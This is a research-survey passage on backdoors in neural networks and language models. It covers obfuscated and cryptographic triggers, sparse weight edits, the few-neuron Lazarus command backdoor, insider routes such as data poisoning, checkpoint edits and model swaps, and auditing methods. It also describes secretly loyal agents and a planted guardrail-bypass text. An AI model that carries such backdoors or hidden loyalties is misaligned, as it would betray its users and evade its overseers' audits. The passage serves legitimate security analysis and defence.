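Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of ten types of clothing. The network's frozen first layer compressed each image from 784 pixels to 256 values. The team trained the network to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that represent an image's content, because a classifier's ten-value output would have broken the rule against later compression. They also added a training penalty to limit how much the later layers distorted distances.

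A simple linear classifier using the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, against at most 84% for purely linear models. The team then added an enlarged version of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed another picture of an ankle boot. To make room for the enlarged key, the team had to make the images greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

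The theorem guarantees very little at this size. The compression ratio is only about 3, so 2^(*n*/*m*) is about 8, while √(*nm*) is 448. The guaranteed strength is therefore well below 1, even before any loss in the later layers. Bogdanov and colleagues report that they can make the collisions closer by orders of magnitude, depending on how much statistical undetectability they require, but they did not estimate the distance between their rigged and honest networks. The sum-of-squares test gives a rough lower limit on that distance. An honest table of this shape has an expected total of 200,704 with a standard deviation of about 634, and the rigging lowers the total by about 256. A single sum is therefore enough to guess correctly about 58% of the time whether a table is rigged.

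In a separate experiment on a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted key gave an output of length about 10^(−10), while three search algorithms found nothing below 0.03. The key's advantage was far larger than the theorem guarantees. But an honest table of this size would almost never have such a precise key, so an exhaustive search could reveal the rigging. The paper acknowledges that statistical undetectability fails here and suggests, without proof, that it is plausible no efficient test could exploit the difference.

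### Obfuscated networks

Kalavasis and colleagues give the attacker much more control, but their method needs a much stranger honest model. It relies on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can see how it works. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explains in *Obfuscation* (2026) that programmers have long done this informally by shuffling a program's logic, and that others regularly undo it. A 2001 result showed that ideal obfuscation, in which the rewritten code reveals nothing more than querying the program would, is impossible.

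Cryptographers then pursued a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, and one of them is scrambled with iO, no efficient test can determine which one was scrambled. In 2021 researchers showed how to build iO from well-studied assumptions.

A backdoored model gives different outputs from a clean one on some inputs, so iO can't hide the backdoor directly. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one.

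1. The attacker chooses a secret seed of, for example, 128 bits, stretches it to 256 bits and stores the result in the model. The model applies the generator to a designated part of every input and activates the payload if the result matches the stored string.
2. Now imagine a dud version of the same model, in which the stored string is truly random. There are 2^256 possible strings and only 2^128 seeds, so almost certainly no seed produces the stored one. The check never succeeds, and the dud gives exactly the same outputs as a clean model. After iO, no efficient test can tell the dud from the clean model.
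3. The dud and the backdoored model differ only in whether the stored string is random or pseudorandom, which no efficient test can determine either. The backdoored model is therefore indistinguishable from the clean one.

For classifiers, the attacker also adds a signature check like the one in the 2022 paper, so that someone who sees a triggered input can't make new ones. The trigger occupies the least significant digits of the input and forces the model to give an output the attacker chose in advance. The attacker can start from a network trained by any method. Kalavasis and colleagues thus describe a backdoor that nobody can find in the weights and nobody can copy, two properties that the 2022 constructions achieved only separately.

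### The honest model has to be obfuscated too

The proof compares the backdoored network with one made by an honest developer. The honest developer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, scrambles the circuit with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and converts the result back into a network. The attacker does the same but adds the backdoor just before scrambling the circuit.

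Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers have reasons to obfuscate their models. By doing so, a company could let customers run a model on their own machines without revealing its design or training data. The motive is sensible, but without a usable form of iO, an attacker would have no honest obfuscated networks to hide among. An obfuscated circuit would stand out among ordinary trained weights. Bogdanov and colleagues make a similar objection, and call these honest models more contrived and less natural than their own.

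The honest circuit also has to be as large as the backdoored one, because iO only hides the difference between programs of equal size. An honest developer would have to pad the circuit with idle gates to match that size.

An insider would also face the problem that the trained network exists in readable form before anyone obfuscates it. Colleagues who kept a copy could obfuscate it themselves and release their own version.

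### A second language model as the payload

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models, where the payload can be an entire malicious model. The released model behaves like the honest one unless the trigger is present, when it behaves like the malicious one. Their examples of misuse include a student altering academic records and a company manipulating ticket prices.

Text has no least significant digits, so the attacker must hide the trigger another way. For their theorem, Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which hides a secret message inside an ordinary-looking prompt. They don't build one, but give the example of a correctly spelled word standing for 0 and a common typo for 1. Hiding a random 128-bit seed this way would take at least 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled, though a better scheme could be less obvious.

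The language-model version also drops the signature check, because it is unclear which part of a text the attacker should sign, so someone who saw a triggered prompt could at least reuse it. The size requirement becomes severe, since an honest model would need padding to match the size of a circuit that contains two language models.

### The cost of obfuscation

Nobody can currently run iO on anything close to a language model. Buterin (2026) estimates in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that the most conservative constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) presents a newer scheme that relies on less tested assumptions to reduce the running time. It makes one major step at least 2^118 times faster, but another step still takes up most of the running time. The paper's abstract, last revised in June 2026, describes iO as "far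 from practical".

The 2026 roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*, an Ethereum research project, set a target of obfuscating a program with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words and word fragments) contains well over 10,000 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters also performs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, and each operation takes many logic gates.

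A third approach, local mixing, adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. No proof links its security to a well-studied hard problem, and Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls it "a wild and risky bet". Kalavasis and colleagues suggest using heuristic obfuscation to make their attack practical. An attacker who did this would lose the proof and have to rely on nobody finding a way to undo the scrambling.

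### Triggers that nobody can search for

Draguns and colleagues build cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, without using obfuscation. Their goal is a backdoor that is unelicitable, meaning that no efficient search can find an input that activates it. Kaneko classes this as a direct weight construction, because the attacker writes the verifier into the model instead of training the model to learn it.

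Password storage shows why this can work. A well-designed website stores the output of a one-way function applied to a user's password, not the password itself. When the user logs in, the website applies the same function to what they type and compares the results. Someone who steals the stored value can see that there is a password check but can't work backwards to the password. In the same way, a transformer's weights can contain everything needed to recognise a trigger without containing the trigger.

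Defenders commonly look for backdoors by starting with some input and repeatedly adjusting it to bring the model closer to the suspicious behaviour. A good cryptographic check defeats this method because an almost correct trigger fails just as completely as a random one, so the defender can't tell whether an adjustment brought the input closer to the trigger. Testing more prompts doesn't help either if the trigger is long and random.

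But an unelicitable backdoor may still be detectable. Bogdanov and colleagues list this work among those with no proof of undetectability, as far as they know. As with the signature checker from 2022, a defender who recognised the check could disable it, or refuse to use the model, without learning the trigger.

Finding the check in a large model might still be difficult, because a transformer has billions of weights and researchers understand only a small part of what most of them do. But exact cryptographic logic probably requires regular patterns of weights that ordinary training rarely produces, and a defender could look for those patterns. Long signatures can also take a long time to process. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) attached a signature checker to image classifiers. In the worst case, extracting the hidden message and signature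 took 25.8 times as long as the classification.

### Models trained end to end

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier guarantees as limited to stylised architectures. This left open whether comparable guarantees hold for modern networks in which every layer is trained, as is normal for large language models.

Part of Bogdanov and colleagues' argument still applies when the first layer is trained. If an attacker rigs only the starting weights, and their distribution is close to the honest one, then the distributions of finished models are just as close, whatever training does. Training therefore doesn't make the tampering detectable, though it might remove the backdoor.

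Suppose training changes each first-layer weight by about 1% of its typical size, in a way unrelated to the key. Then *a*·*z* grows from almost zero to about 0.01 × √*n*. In the example with 10,000 inputs, κ rises from 10^(−30) to 0.01. At about that value, the proof that outsiders can't find equally good keys stops applying. The key might still work better than a random one, but it would no longer have an exponential advantage.

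Text causes another difficulty. A language model represents each token as a list with one position per vocabulary entry, all zeros except a single 1, and multiplies that list by a table of weights. This step does compress the input, often from around 100,000 positions to a few thousand. But even if a developer left the table random and frozen, adding or subtracting 1 at every position would give a list that corresponds to no token, so nobody could type the triggered input. Collisions would also be of little use, because anyone can find two differently worded questions that get nearly the same answer.

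The obfuscation theorem allows ordinary end-to-end training, but the trained model must then go through a scrambling step that ordinary developers don't perform. Draguns and colleagues work with transformers but don't prove that their additions can't be distinguished from trained weights. Therefore, none of the three constructions provides an undetectable backdoor in a large language model trained and released in the usual way.

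### The payloads an insider might want

The feared payloads also differ from most of those in the proofs, which flip a classifier's answer or produce a collision. A secretly loyal model might give slanted advice, weaken the code it writes or help a particular person gain power, and it would have to judge what serves that person in situations its creator never saw. Kalavasis and colleagues come closest to this, since their malicious model could have any behaviour, including a secret loyalty. But they take that model as given, so the attacker would still have to create it by some other means, and only obfuscation would hide it.

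The payload, meaning the weights that produce the disloyal behaviour, is present in the model even while the trigger is locked. A defender might recognise it without knowing how to unlock the trigger.

Cryptographic triggers also don't suit backdoors that ordinary users have to set off. Suppose an executive wants a model to favour the company whenever a user asks about its competitors. Ordinary users have no secret key, so the trigger has to work without one. A tester who asks similar questions can then set it off too, so the trigger can't be cryptographically hard to find.

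An insider might instead want to give secret orders to a deployed model. If the model works as an agent inside a company or government, the insider could activate it at a chosen time with a signed command that testers and rivals could not forge. A cryptographic lock suits this purpose very well, but the proofs do not show how to hide the lock and the payload among ordinary trained weights.

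## Backdoors in pre-trained classifiers, and what they are compared with

Most of these proofs concern models that can fairly be called toys. The best answer to that criticism came in 2026, when two teams planted backdoors in image classifiers trained by ordinary methods. Choudhary and colleagues prove that their backdoor is undetectable, given a hardness assumption. Eggen and colleagues, in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, only conjecture that theirs is. Both claims depend heavily on what the examiner compares the suspect model with.

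### A sparse change under a layer of noise

An image classifier usually has two parts. An encoder turns the picture into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. One or more fully connected layers then turn the features into a score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. In a fully connected layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so each output has its own column of weights. Sparse Backdoor, an attack by Choudhary and colleagues, changes only these columns and leaves the encoder unchanged.

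1. The attacker picks a secret direction *s* in the space of features. It is sparse, involving for instance 22 features out of 512.
2. The attacker searches for a trigger, a faint pattern that pushes the features of any picture along *s*. The pattern changes no pixel value by more than 24 on a scale of 255.
3. The attacker adds a random multiple of *s* to each chosen column. The target class gets the largest positive multiple, so a push along *s* raises its score the most. If there are several fully connected layers, the earlier ones relay the push along secret directions of their own.
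4. The attacker adds independent normal noise, called dither, to every weight in the same columns.

An ordinary picture's features should point only slightly along *s*, so the added multiples should hardly affect its scores. The noise is there for the proof and doesn't help the attack.

Let *w* be an original column. The proof compares the backdoored column, *w* + noise + a multiple of *s*, with a clean column, *w* + noise. The examiner may know *w*, and can then subtract it and divide by the noise's standard deviation. This leaves either standard normal noise or noise with extra variance θ along a hidden sparse direction. Telling these two apart is Sparse PCA, the problem behind the 2022 ReLU construction, so an efficient test that distinguished the models would also solve Sparse PCA. For networks with several fully connected layers, the proof switches one layer at a time from noise alone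 to noise plus backdoor, and each switch adds only a vanishing amount to the examiner's advantage.

The problem is hard only if the extra variance θ is much smaller than *k*√(log *d*/*m*), where *k* is the number of features in the secret direction, *d* is the total number of features and *m* is the number of changed columns.

The noisy copy also has to be clean, and the proof needs a condition on margins to show this. A classifier's margin on a picture is the gap between its highest score and the runner-up. If a picture scores 9 for cat and 6 for dog, the margin is 3, and noise that moves each score by less than 1.5 can't change the answer. Choudhary and colleagues assume that nearly all ordinary pictures have at least a fixed margin, and that the attacker keeps the noise low enough to move every score by less than half that margin. The noisy copy then gives nearly all ordinary pictures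 the same label as the original. In their tests, the two gave the same label to between 97.17% and 99.97% of pictures.

Pictures containing the trigger are not ordinary, so the margin condition implies little about them. The evidence about them comes from experiments, in which the trigger produced the target class about equally often on the clean model and on its noisy copy, for example 18.6% and 18.8% of the time in one setting.

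### Attack success and its cost in accuracy

Choudhary and colleagues tried the attack on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a deeper, widely used one (ResNet-18), and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives their average results over ten runs on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

| Architecture | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack | Attack success rate |
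|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

On two other datasets, one of house numbers and one of traffic signs, the success rate ranged from 60.8% to 95.5%, and accuracy fell by as much as 9.1 points.

An accuracy loss of that size is a problem for undetectability, because a defender can look for it by counting mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored ResNet-18 models averaged 78.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, while their noisy clean copies averaged 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If both distributions are roughly normal, a defender who rejects every model below 85.5% will be right about 97% of the time, which is an advantage of about 0.93. This test would be much less useful against the vision transformer, which lost little accuracy.

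The team instead tested three published detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small change to the pixels can make the classifier predict, FeatureRE searches among the features, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. Their average advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21 respectively, with an overall mean of 0.12.

Even 0.12 probably overstates how well these detectors work. Each setting had only ten backdoored and ten clean models, and the measure counts a difference in either direction as an advantage, so a detector that flagged 30% of all models at random would score about 0.16 on average. Neural Cleanse flagged the clean copies slightly more often than the backdoored ones. UNICORN may have detected a real difference, since it reached 0.5 in two of the nine settings. So these detectors fail against this attack, but none of them examines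 how the weights have changed, which is the evidence the theorem is about.

### The tested models fall outside the theorem

For the ResNet-18 models, the hardness condition requires θ to be much smaller than about 17, but the team used values above 9,000. Every setting they report exceeds the threshold by a factor of more than 100.

Choudhary and colleagues give the figures and note that the ratio of θ to *k* doesn't rise systematically with the width of the layer. They consider this compatible with a condition about ever wider layers. That is true, but if the ratio stayed at 419, the lowest they used for ResNet-18, and the attacker changed ten columns, the threshold would be high enough only if the layer's width were a number with about 760,000 digits.

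At the tested settings, someone who knows the original weights could expose the backdoor by subtracting the original columns from the suspect ones and measuring how much of the difference lies along a single direction. For ten columns of 512 weights, that share is about 13% for pure noise and about 95% with θ at 9,000. Ordinary PCA is enough, because a spike this strong can be detected without exploiting its sparsity.

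Choudhary and colleagues argue that they didn't need to build a detector tailored to their attack because their theorem covers every efficient detector, but this is true only where the theorem's condition is met. They have proved that a weak enough spike is hidden and shown that a strong one works, but they haven't shown that a single spike can be both hidden and effective. The proof is still an advance on earlier ones because it starts from weights produced by ordinary training. They also leave open whether suitable triggers exist for text, where an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they could change a pixel by a few parts in 255.

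### Amplifying a direction the network has learned

Eggen and colleagues use a direction the network already has instead of adding a new one. A network that can tell deer from horses must have a direction in its internal activations along which the two differ. To find it, the attacker fits a simple linear classifier to the activations for a sample of deer and horses. The attacker then keeps only the classifier's largest coefficients and scales up the network's weights along the resulting direction. Adding a faint, separately optimised pattern to a picture of a deer moves its activations far enough along this direction that the network classifies it as a horse.

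To make room for the change, the team inserted an extra layer just before the output, trained the network, stretched that layer and then merged it into the output layer. The finished model has the standard architecture. They tested sixteen combinations of model, dataset and class pair, using ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The attack success rate ranged from 85% to 100%. Accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points for ResNet-18 and up to three for the transformer.

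Some of that success did not depend on the backdoor, because the same triggers also fooled the clean models, at rates from 0% to 96%. The transformer's "car to truck" attack worked 91% of the time on the clean model and 95% on the backdoored one. The team had tuned these triggers on the backdoored models, so triggers tuned on the clean models might have fooled them more often. In other cases the change to the weights clearly mattered. One trigger that never worked on a clean transformer made the backdoored version mistake one type of white blood cell for another 89% of the time.

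The backdoor resisted several defences that the team allowed to reduce accuracy by up to five points. After pruning, which removes units that seem inactive on clean data, the attack still worked on 44% to 100% of triggered inputs. The range was 35% to 100% after clipping extreme weights and 55% to 100% after adding random noise to the weights. Neural Cleanse found the target class in none of the sixteen cases. Another detector, SmoothInv, built triggers that worked for non-target classes too, so it couldn't reliably identify the target. Five rounds of fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor either.

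Eggen and colleagues say they have no proof that the backdoor is undetectable, even though it survives these defences. An examiner would have to decide whether a single set of weights came from honest training alone or from honest training followed by a stretch. Nobody can write down the distribution of honestly trained weights, so nobody has reduced this question to a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The secret direction isn't random either, and Eggen and colleagues concede that an examiner could estimate it. They also assume that the examiner knows how strong the stretch is. They conjecture that no practical test would be much use even then, because trained networks already contain many strong directions. This is plausible, but they can't yet say how small the stretch has to be to avoid detection.

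The conjecture also assumes that the examiner has no clean model and can't train one, for lack of computing power, expertise or the full training data. This assumption fits a customer who has outsourced all of the training, but it poorly fits an insider's colleagues, who would normally have all three.

### Indistinguishable from what?

Eggen and colleagues object that the clean models in Choudhary and colleagues' proof are not natural, because ordinary training doesn't end with adding random noise to the last layer. This objection doesn't apply to the 2022 proofs or to Bogdanov and colleagues' proof, because their clean models come from a specified honest training procedure.

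Choudhary and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that a sound detector should not reject a model that behaves identically to a clean one. The noisy copy behaves like the original, so a sound detector has to accept it. If no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the noisy copy, the detector has to accept the backdoored model about as often. The argument does not depend on anyone producing a noisy copy in practice, because the copy only has to serve as a counterexample.

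The argument works against a detector that must never flag a harmless model, provided "identically" is read as "on nearly all inputs", which is what the measured agreement supports. But someone deciding whether to deploy a model can accept rejecting some harmless ones. If honest developers never add this noise, a company can refuse every model that carries it, which keeps out the backdoored models along with a few harmless ones. Choudhary and colleagues define "clean" purely by behaviour, which excludes any evidence about how the weights came to have their values.

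An examiner who has only the finished model file might not be able to tell that it contains added noise, and the proof doesn't settle whether they could. If they also had the original model, they could tell immediately.

### An auditor who kept the original

Suppose a company saves a checkpoint (a copy of all the weights) of a ResNet-18 classifier on Monday, and on Friday an auditor compares the checkpoint with the file in use. The company has no record of training or converting the model in between, yet all 5,120 weights in the last layer have changed. Suppose also that whoever changed them kept θ low enough for the theorem to apply.

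If the clean reference is Monday's file, the auditor can use a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, to identify a changed file every time, an advantage of 1. If the clean reference is Monday's file plus random noise, the advantage is close to 0, even though the auditor has the same two files and the attack is the same. The theorem already allows the auditor to know the original weights, so having Monday's file doesn't refute it. The file lets the auditor check whether anything changed, which is easier than telling a backdoor from random noise.

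The auditor now knows that somebody changed the model, but not whether the change is a backdoor. A colleague may have added noise as an experiment, or fine-tuned the model and forgotten to record it. To prove there is a backdoor, the auditor would have to find the trigger or the secret direction, and the difference between the files may not reveal either. For many purposes the company doesn't need that proof, because it can go back to Monday's file and ask who replaced it.

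Comparing a model with a saved copy can reveal a backdoor only if the saved copy is clean. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a checksum can establish that two files are equal, but not that either is benign. If the insider planted the backdoor before the copy was saved, both files will contain it and the comparison will find no difference.

The case is also unusually simple because there was no legitimate reason for any weight to change. AI companies fine-tune their models repeatedly, and a full fine-tune can change nearly every weight. An insider who makes an edit during an approved fine-tune has a recorded reason for the file to be different. The edited model should then be compared with the models that fine-tuning without tampering might have produced from the same checkpoint, and none of the proofs makes that comparison.

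### What the difference between two files can show

Experiments on language models suggest that a backdoor is still much easier to detect with the original weights. Tanveer planted one in Phi-2 in 332 seconds by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters (0.0002%). The trigger made the model print a short marker. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. But the edit stood out when the weights were compared. Tanveer measured how far each row of weights had moved and flagged any row more than 3 standard deviations from the average. The most extreme row in Phi-2 was 226 standard deviations away.

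Without the clean weights, Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", the same label it gave all 17 clean models.

Zhong and Raghunathan found a similar contrast in *Watch the Weights* (2025). Their method flags prompts at run time by checking whether they activate the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most. It caught every triggered prompt on five poisoned models. When they analysed the fine-tuned weights without first subtracting the base model's, it caught every triggered prompt on only two of the five, and on one it did no better than chance. Even with the subtraction, the method flags between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts across a wider range of backdoors, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026).

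Even a striking difference doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Two of Tanveer's other edited models had rows that were outliers by 105 and 92 standard deviations, but the planted output didn't appear when Tanveer tested them. Harmless fine-tuning also produced anomalies.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried to find out what a change to a model's weights does by translating the change into words. They fine-tuned backdoors into a model with 4 billion parameters, including one that made it bring up whales. For each layer, they took the directions that the changed weights write most strongly into the model's internal state and ranked the vocabulary by how well each word matched. The best method put a word that named the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But they knew which word to look for, and a real auditor would have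 to pick it out from many lists.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A related method that searches for the trigger ranked it just as high in these controls, which had no backdoor, as in the backdoored models. The method had found what fine-tuning made the model sensitive to, so an auditor would still have to run the model on each candidate to see whether its behavior changed.

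## What an insider can change, and which route each proof needs

The contractor in the 2022 paper controls everything that happens before delivery, and the bank sees no earlier checkpoints, logs or code. At an AI company, by contrast, one team collects the training text, another writes the training code, and others fine-tune, test and release the model. An insider therefore usually controls only part of the process. Colleagues can open many of the files involved, and later stages change the model after the insider has finished with it.

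However, the employee can learn how the company filters its data, which tests a model has to pass and when the last test is. Some of the proofs also require much less control than the contractor has, because the attacker rigs only the random numbers at the start and honest colleagues could do the rest.

### What each route needs and leaves behind

Poisoning the pre-training data needs no inside access, because companies train on public text and anyone can publish some. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and the text then let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. An outsider can't know whether the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. An insider who can read the filters, or add files to the training set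 directly, is more likely to succeed. The poisoned documents remain in the stored data for anyone to find, but they may be a few hundred among many millions.

Later training might weaken a backdoor planted this early, but it doesn't always. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper mainly about direct weight edits, cites an experiment in which poisoned pre-training data gave AI agents a command-running backdoor that survived clean post-training.

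Post-training data, which includes fine-tuning examples and human ratings of answers, comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, although outsiders can press the thumbs-up button on answers they want the model to repeat. Banerjee and Aarne think that companies probably vet this data less strictly, because they expect attacks on public web text and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. Simple attacks leave the trigger in plain text in the dataset, but more careful ones may not. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a language model given exact details of how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned samples. A backdoor planted in post-training also goes through fewer later training stages that could undo it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints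 can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's program.

To rig the random numbers, an insider would have to change the program that draws them or replace the file of starting weights. Picking a convenient seed, the short number from which a program generates all its starting weights, is not enough. In the Fourier network that Collins and colleagues built, each of the 1,200 rows had to land within a tenth of a turn of a half-integer. For any one key, an honestly drawn row does so about one time in five, so the chance that a given seed produces 1,200 such rows is about 10^(−839).

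Software teams normally keep a history of who changed which line of code. If the company also saves the seed, a colleague can regenerate the starting weights and compare them with the ones actually used, which takes very little compute relative to training. This check would expose even a backdoor that no efficient test can find by examining the weights, because it only checks whether they came from the recorded seed. If later training changes the rigged layer, it may also weaken the key.

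Anyone with write permission for a stored checkpoint can edit the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne give this route low priority because they expect it to leave clear traces. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise causes a sudden rise in loss, which developers would notice because they record the loss at each checkpoint. But both examples are crude. When Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons in a language model, its predictions on ordinary prompts diverged from the original's by 0.0022 on average. On text that the original model wrote, this divergence equals the rise in loss, and a rise that small probably wouldn't stand out on a chart. Comparing the edited checkpoint with a saved copy of the original would still reveal the change. Later fine-tuning might not undo such an edit, because neurons that are almost inactive on ordinary text receive very little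 gradient from that text.

The remaining route is to replace the deployed model with a compromised one prepared separately. This requires access to the systems that serve the model to users. No training follows that could erode the backdoor, although the next release will overwrite it. The swap also avoids any earlier audit. Banerjee and Aarne consider this a serious concern and recommend checksums and signed checkpoints, which let the company verify at each stage that it is using the file it approved.

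### The constructions by route

Kaneko sorts backdoors by how information about the verifier gets into the model. The information can come through the labels of poisoned examples, training inputs the attacker optimised, the randomness of training or the weights directly. It can also stay outside the model, as a secret someone supplies at run time or an external service the model consults. Kaneko also cites a theoretical result by Christiano and colleagues (2025) that yields backdoors no defence can stop, but in that result the attacker chooses the model's function outright.

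Schneier (2026), in *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models*, quotes the abstract of a paper on encrypting an entire small neural network and embedding it in the weights of a larger one. The larger model decrypts and runs the hidden network only when it receives a secret trigger. The method uses digital lockers, a cryptographic tool that releases its contents only to someone with the right key. Under cryptographic assumptions, the hidden network stays hard to elicit or interpret even for someone who has all the weights.

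The table extends Kaneko's classification to the constructions described so far. "Weaker" means a distinguisher's advantage tends to zero but need not become negligible.

| Construction | Route | Examiner's access | Property claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker (Goldwasser and colleagues; versions by Van Harskamp and by Ngo and colleagues) | Direct change to the finished model | Queries only | Computational undetectability; onlookers can't make new triggers |
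| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues; collision version in Choi and Wu) | Training randomness | Full weights | Computational undetectability |
| Random ReLU network (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Training randomness | Full weights | Weaker computational undetectability, in a proof sketch |
| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Training randomness | Full weights, unlimited computing power | Statistical undetectability; outsiders can't find equally close collisions |
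| Obfuscated network (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Direct change before obfuscation | Full weights after obfuscation | Computational undetectability among obfuscated networks |
| Transformer circuits (Draguns and colleagues) | Direct weight change | Full weights | No efficient search finds a trigger |
| Encrypted network (quoted by Schneier) | Direct weight change | Full weights | Hidden network hard to elicit or interpret |
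| Sparse Backdoor (Choudhary and colleagues) | Direct weight change | Full weights, original weights | Weaker computational undetectability among noisy copies |
| Amplified direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Altered training and direct weight change | Full weights, no clean model | Undetectability conjectured |
| Gibberish trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Pre-training data | Any | None |
| Whale backdoor and others (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Post-training data | Any | None |
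| Phi-2 edit (Tanveer) | Direct weight change | Any | None |
| Seven-neuron edit (Zeng and colleagues) | Direct weight change | Any | None |

Every backdoor construction with a proof needs access to the random numbers, the code or the weights. None uses poisoned data, and Kaneko proves that a cryptographically hard verifier is impossible for poisoned labels. An insider who can only add training examples therefore has no construction with a proof to use.

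### Where researchers expect the attack

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, name data poisoning before or after pre-training as the main danger, partly because they consider the alternatives easy to detect. That reasoning holds for a company that keeps signed checkpoints and checks them, but the seven-neuron edit weakens it for a company that relies on watching the loss.

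Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, says the likely route depends on the company's level of security and describes three levels.

- Under Plan C, the company audits its trained models but can't reliably stop someone from swapping a widely deployed one.
- Under Plan B, it audits its models and also prevents swaps, including changes to the deployed model's standing instructions.
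- Under Plan A, it does both and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into training.

In January 2026 the author suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C. If so, the easiest attack would probably be to swap in a model that the attacker has fine-tuned or prompted to be secretly loyal. An insider who can do this doesn't need an undetectable backdoor, because the compromised model never goes through an audit. The author would put only about 5% of new research effort into Plan C, compared with 55% for Plan B and 40% for Plan A, because better machine learning can't prevent a swap.

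Undetectable backdoors would be more useful to an attacker under Plans A and B, where the implant has to pass an audit. Plan A's record of the training data wouldn't expose the proved constructions, since none of them is planted through that data. An insider who edited the weights after training but before the audit could also get past the data record and the ban on swaps. To prevent this, the company would have to check that the weights it audits are the ones training produced.

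Banerjee takes a more hopeful view of the defender's position in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026). The essay argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning harmful goals that arise in training without anyone intending them. Banerjee offers five reasons:

1. Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker can run the attacker's procedure themselves and learn what traces it leaves.
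2. The attacker will probably have an AI research agent do the work, so a company can monitor the instructions that people give such agents.
3. Models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty, so they can check one another's work.
4. Once a company traces a loyalty to the person who planted it, it can stop that person from trying again.
5. Auditors can test for loyalty to particular people. Banerjee counts perhaps 25 high-priority candidates, or 500 to 2,000 more doubtful ones if every relevant insider is included.

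The proofs mainly weaken the first and last reasons. In the undetectability game, the distinguisher is given the attack algorithm and can run it freely, but this doesn't help it tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Banerjee presents the first reason only as a possibility. Testing for named beneficiaries also fails if the loyalty appears only after a trigger that the tester can't produce. The proofs don't weaken the other three reasons, because monitoring staff, comparing companies' models and punishing attackers don't require anyone to find a backdoor in the weights.

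### Fewer than ten neurons

A handwritten backdoor doesn't have to use cryptography, and Zeng and colleagues' attack, Lazarus, uses none. It changes the weights of neurons in a language model's last block that barely affect the model's output on ordinary text, so that they produce a fixed command when a trigger appears. The rest of the model is unchanged. The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a date, anywhere in the text that an AI agent reads. The paper names employees with write access to the weights as the insider threat.

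On an 8-billion-parameter model made for terminal work, the team edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the block, using 23 example sessions, seven of them with the trigger. The edited model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of new triggered sessions and in none of the ordinary ones. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was lower, at 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. The team measured what the model would predict at each point in recorded sessions, so the rates don't show how often an agent would carry out the whole attack in a live run.

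Ordinary benchmarks provided little evidence of the edits. On 88 terminal tasks, the clean Qwen model solved 41 and each of two edited versions solved 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The payload is very limited, because each edited neuron supplies about one token. The edit can't make a model give slanted advice or judge what would help a particular person. But if an agent can run commands, one short command can download and start an attacker's program, which can do anything the agent has permission to do. Different agent software expects commands in different formats. A single edit made for several formats succeeded between 26% and 75% of the time, depending on the software.

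Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports results that only partly support its claim that frontier AI agents can detect the attack. Zeng and colleagues gave two frontier models 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones, one at a time, with up to two hours for each. The auditing models had no original weights for comparison and no hint of where to look.

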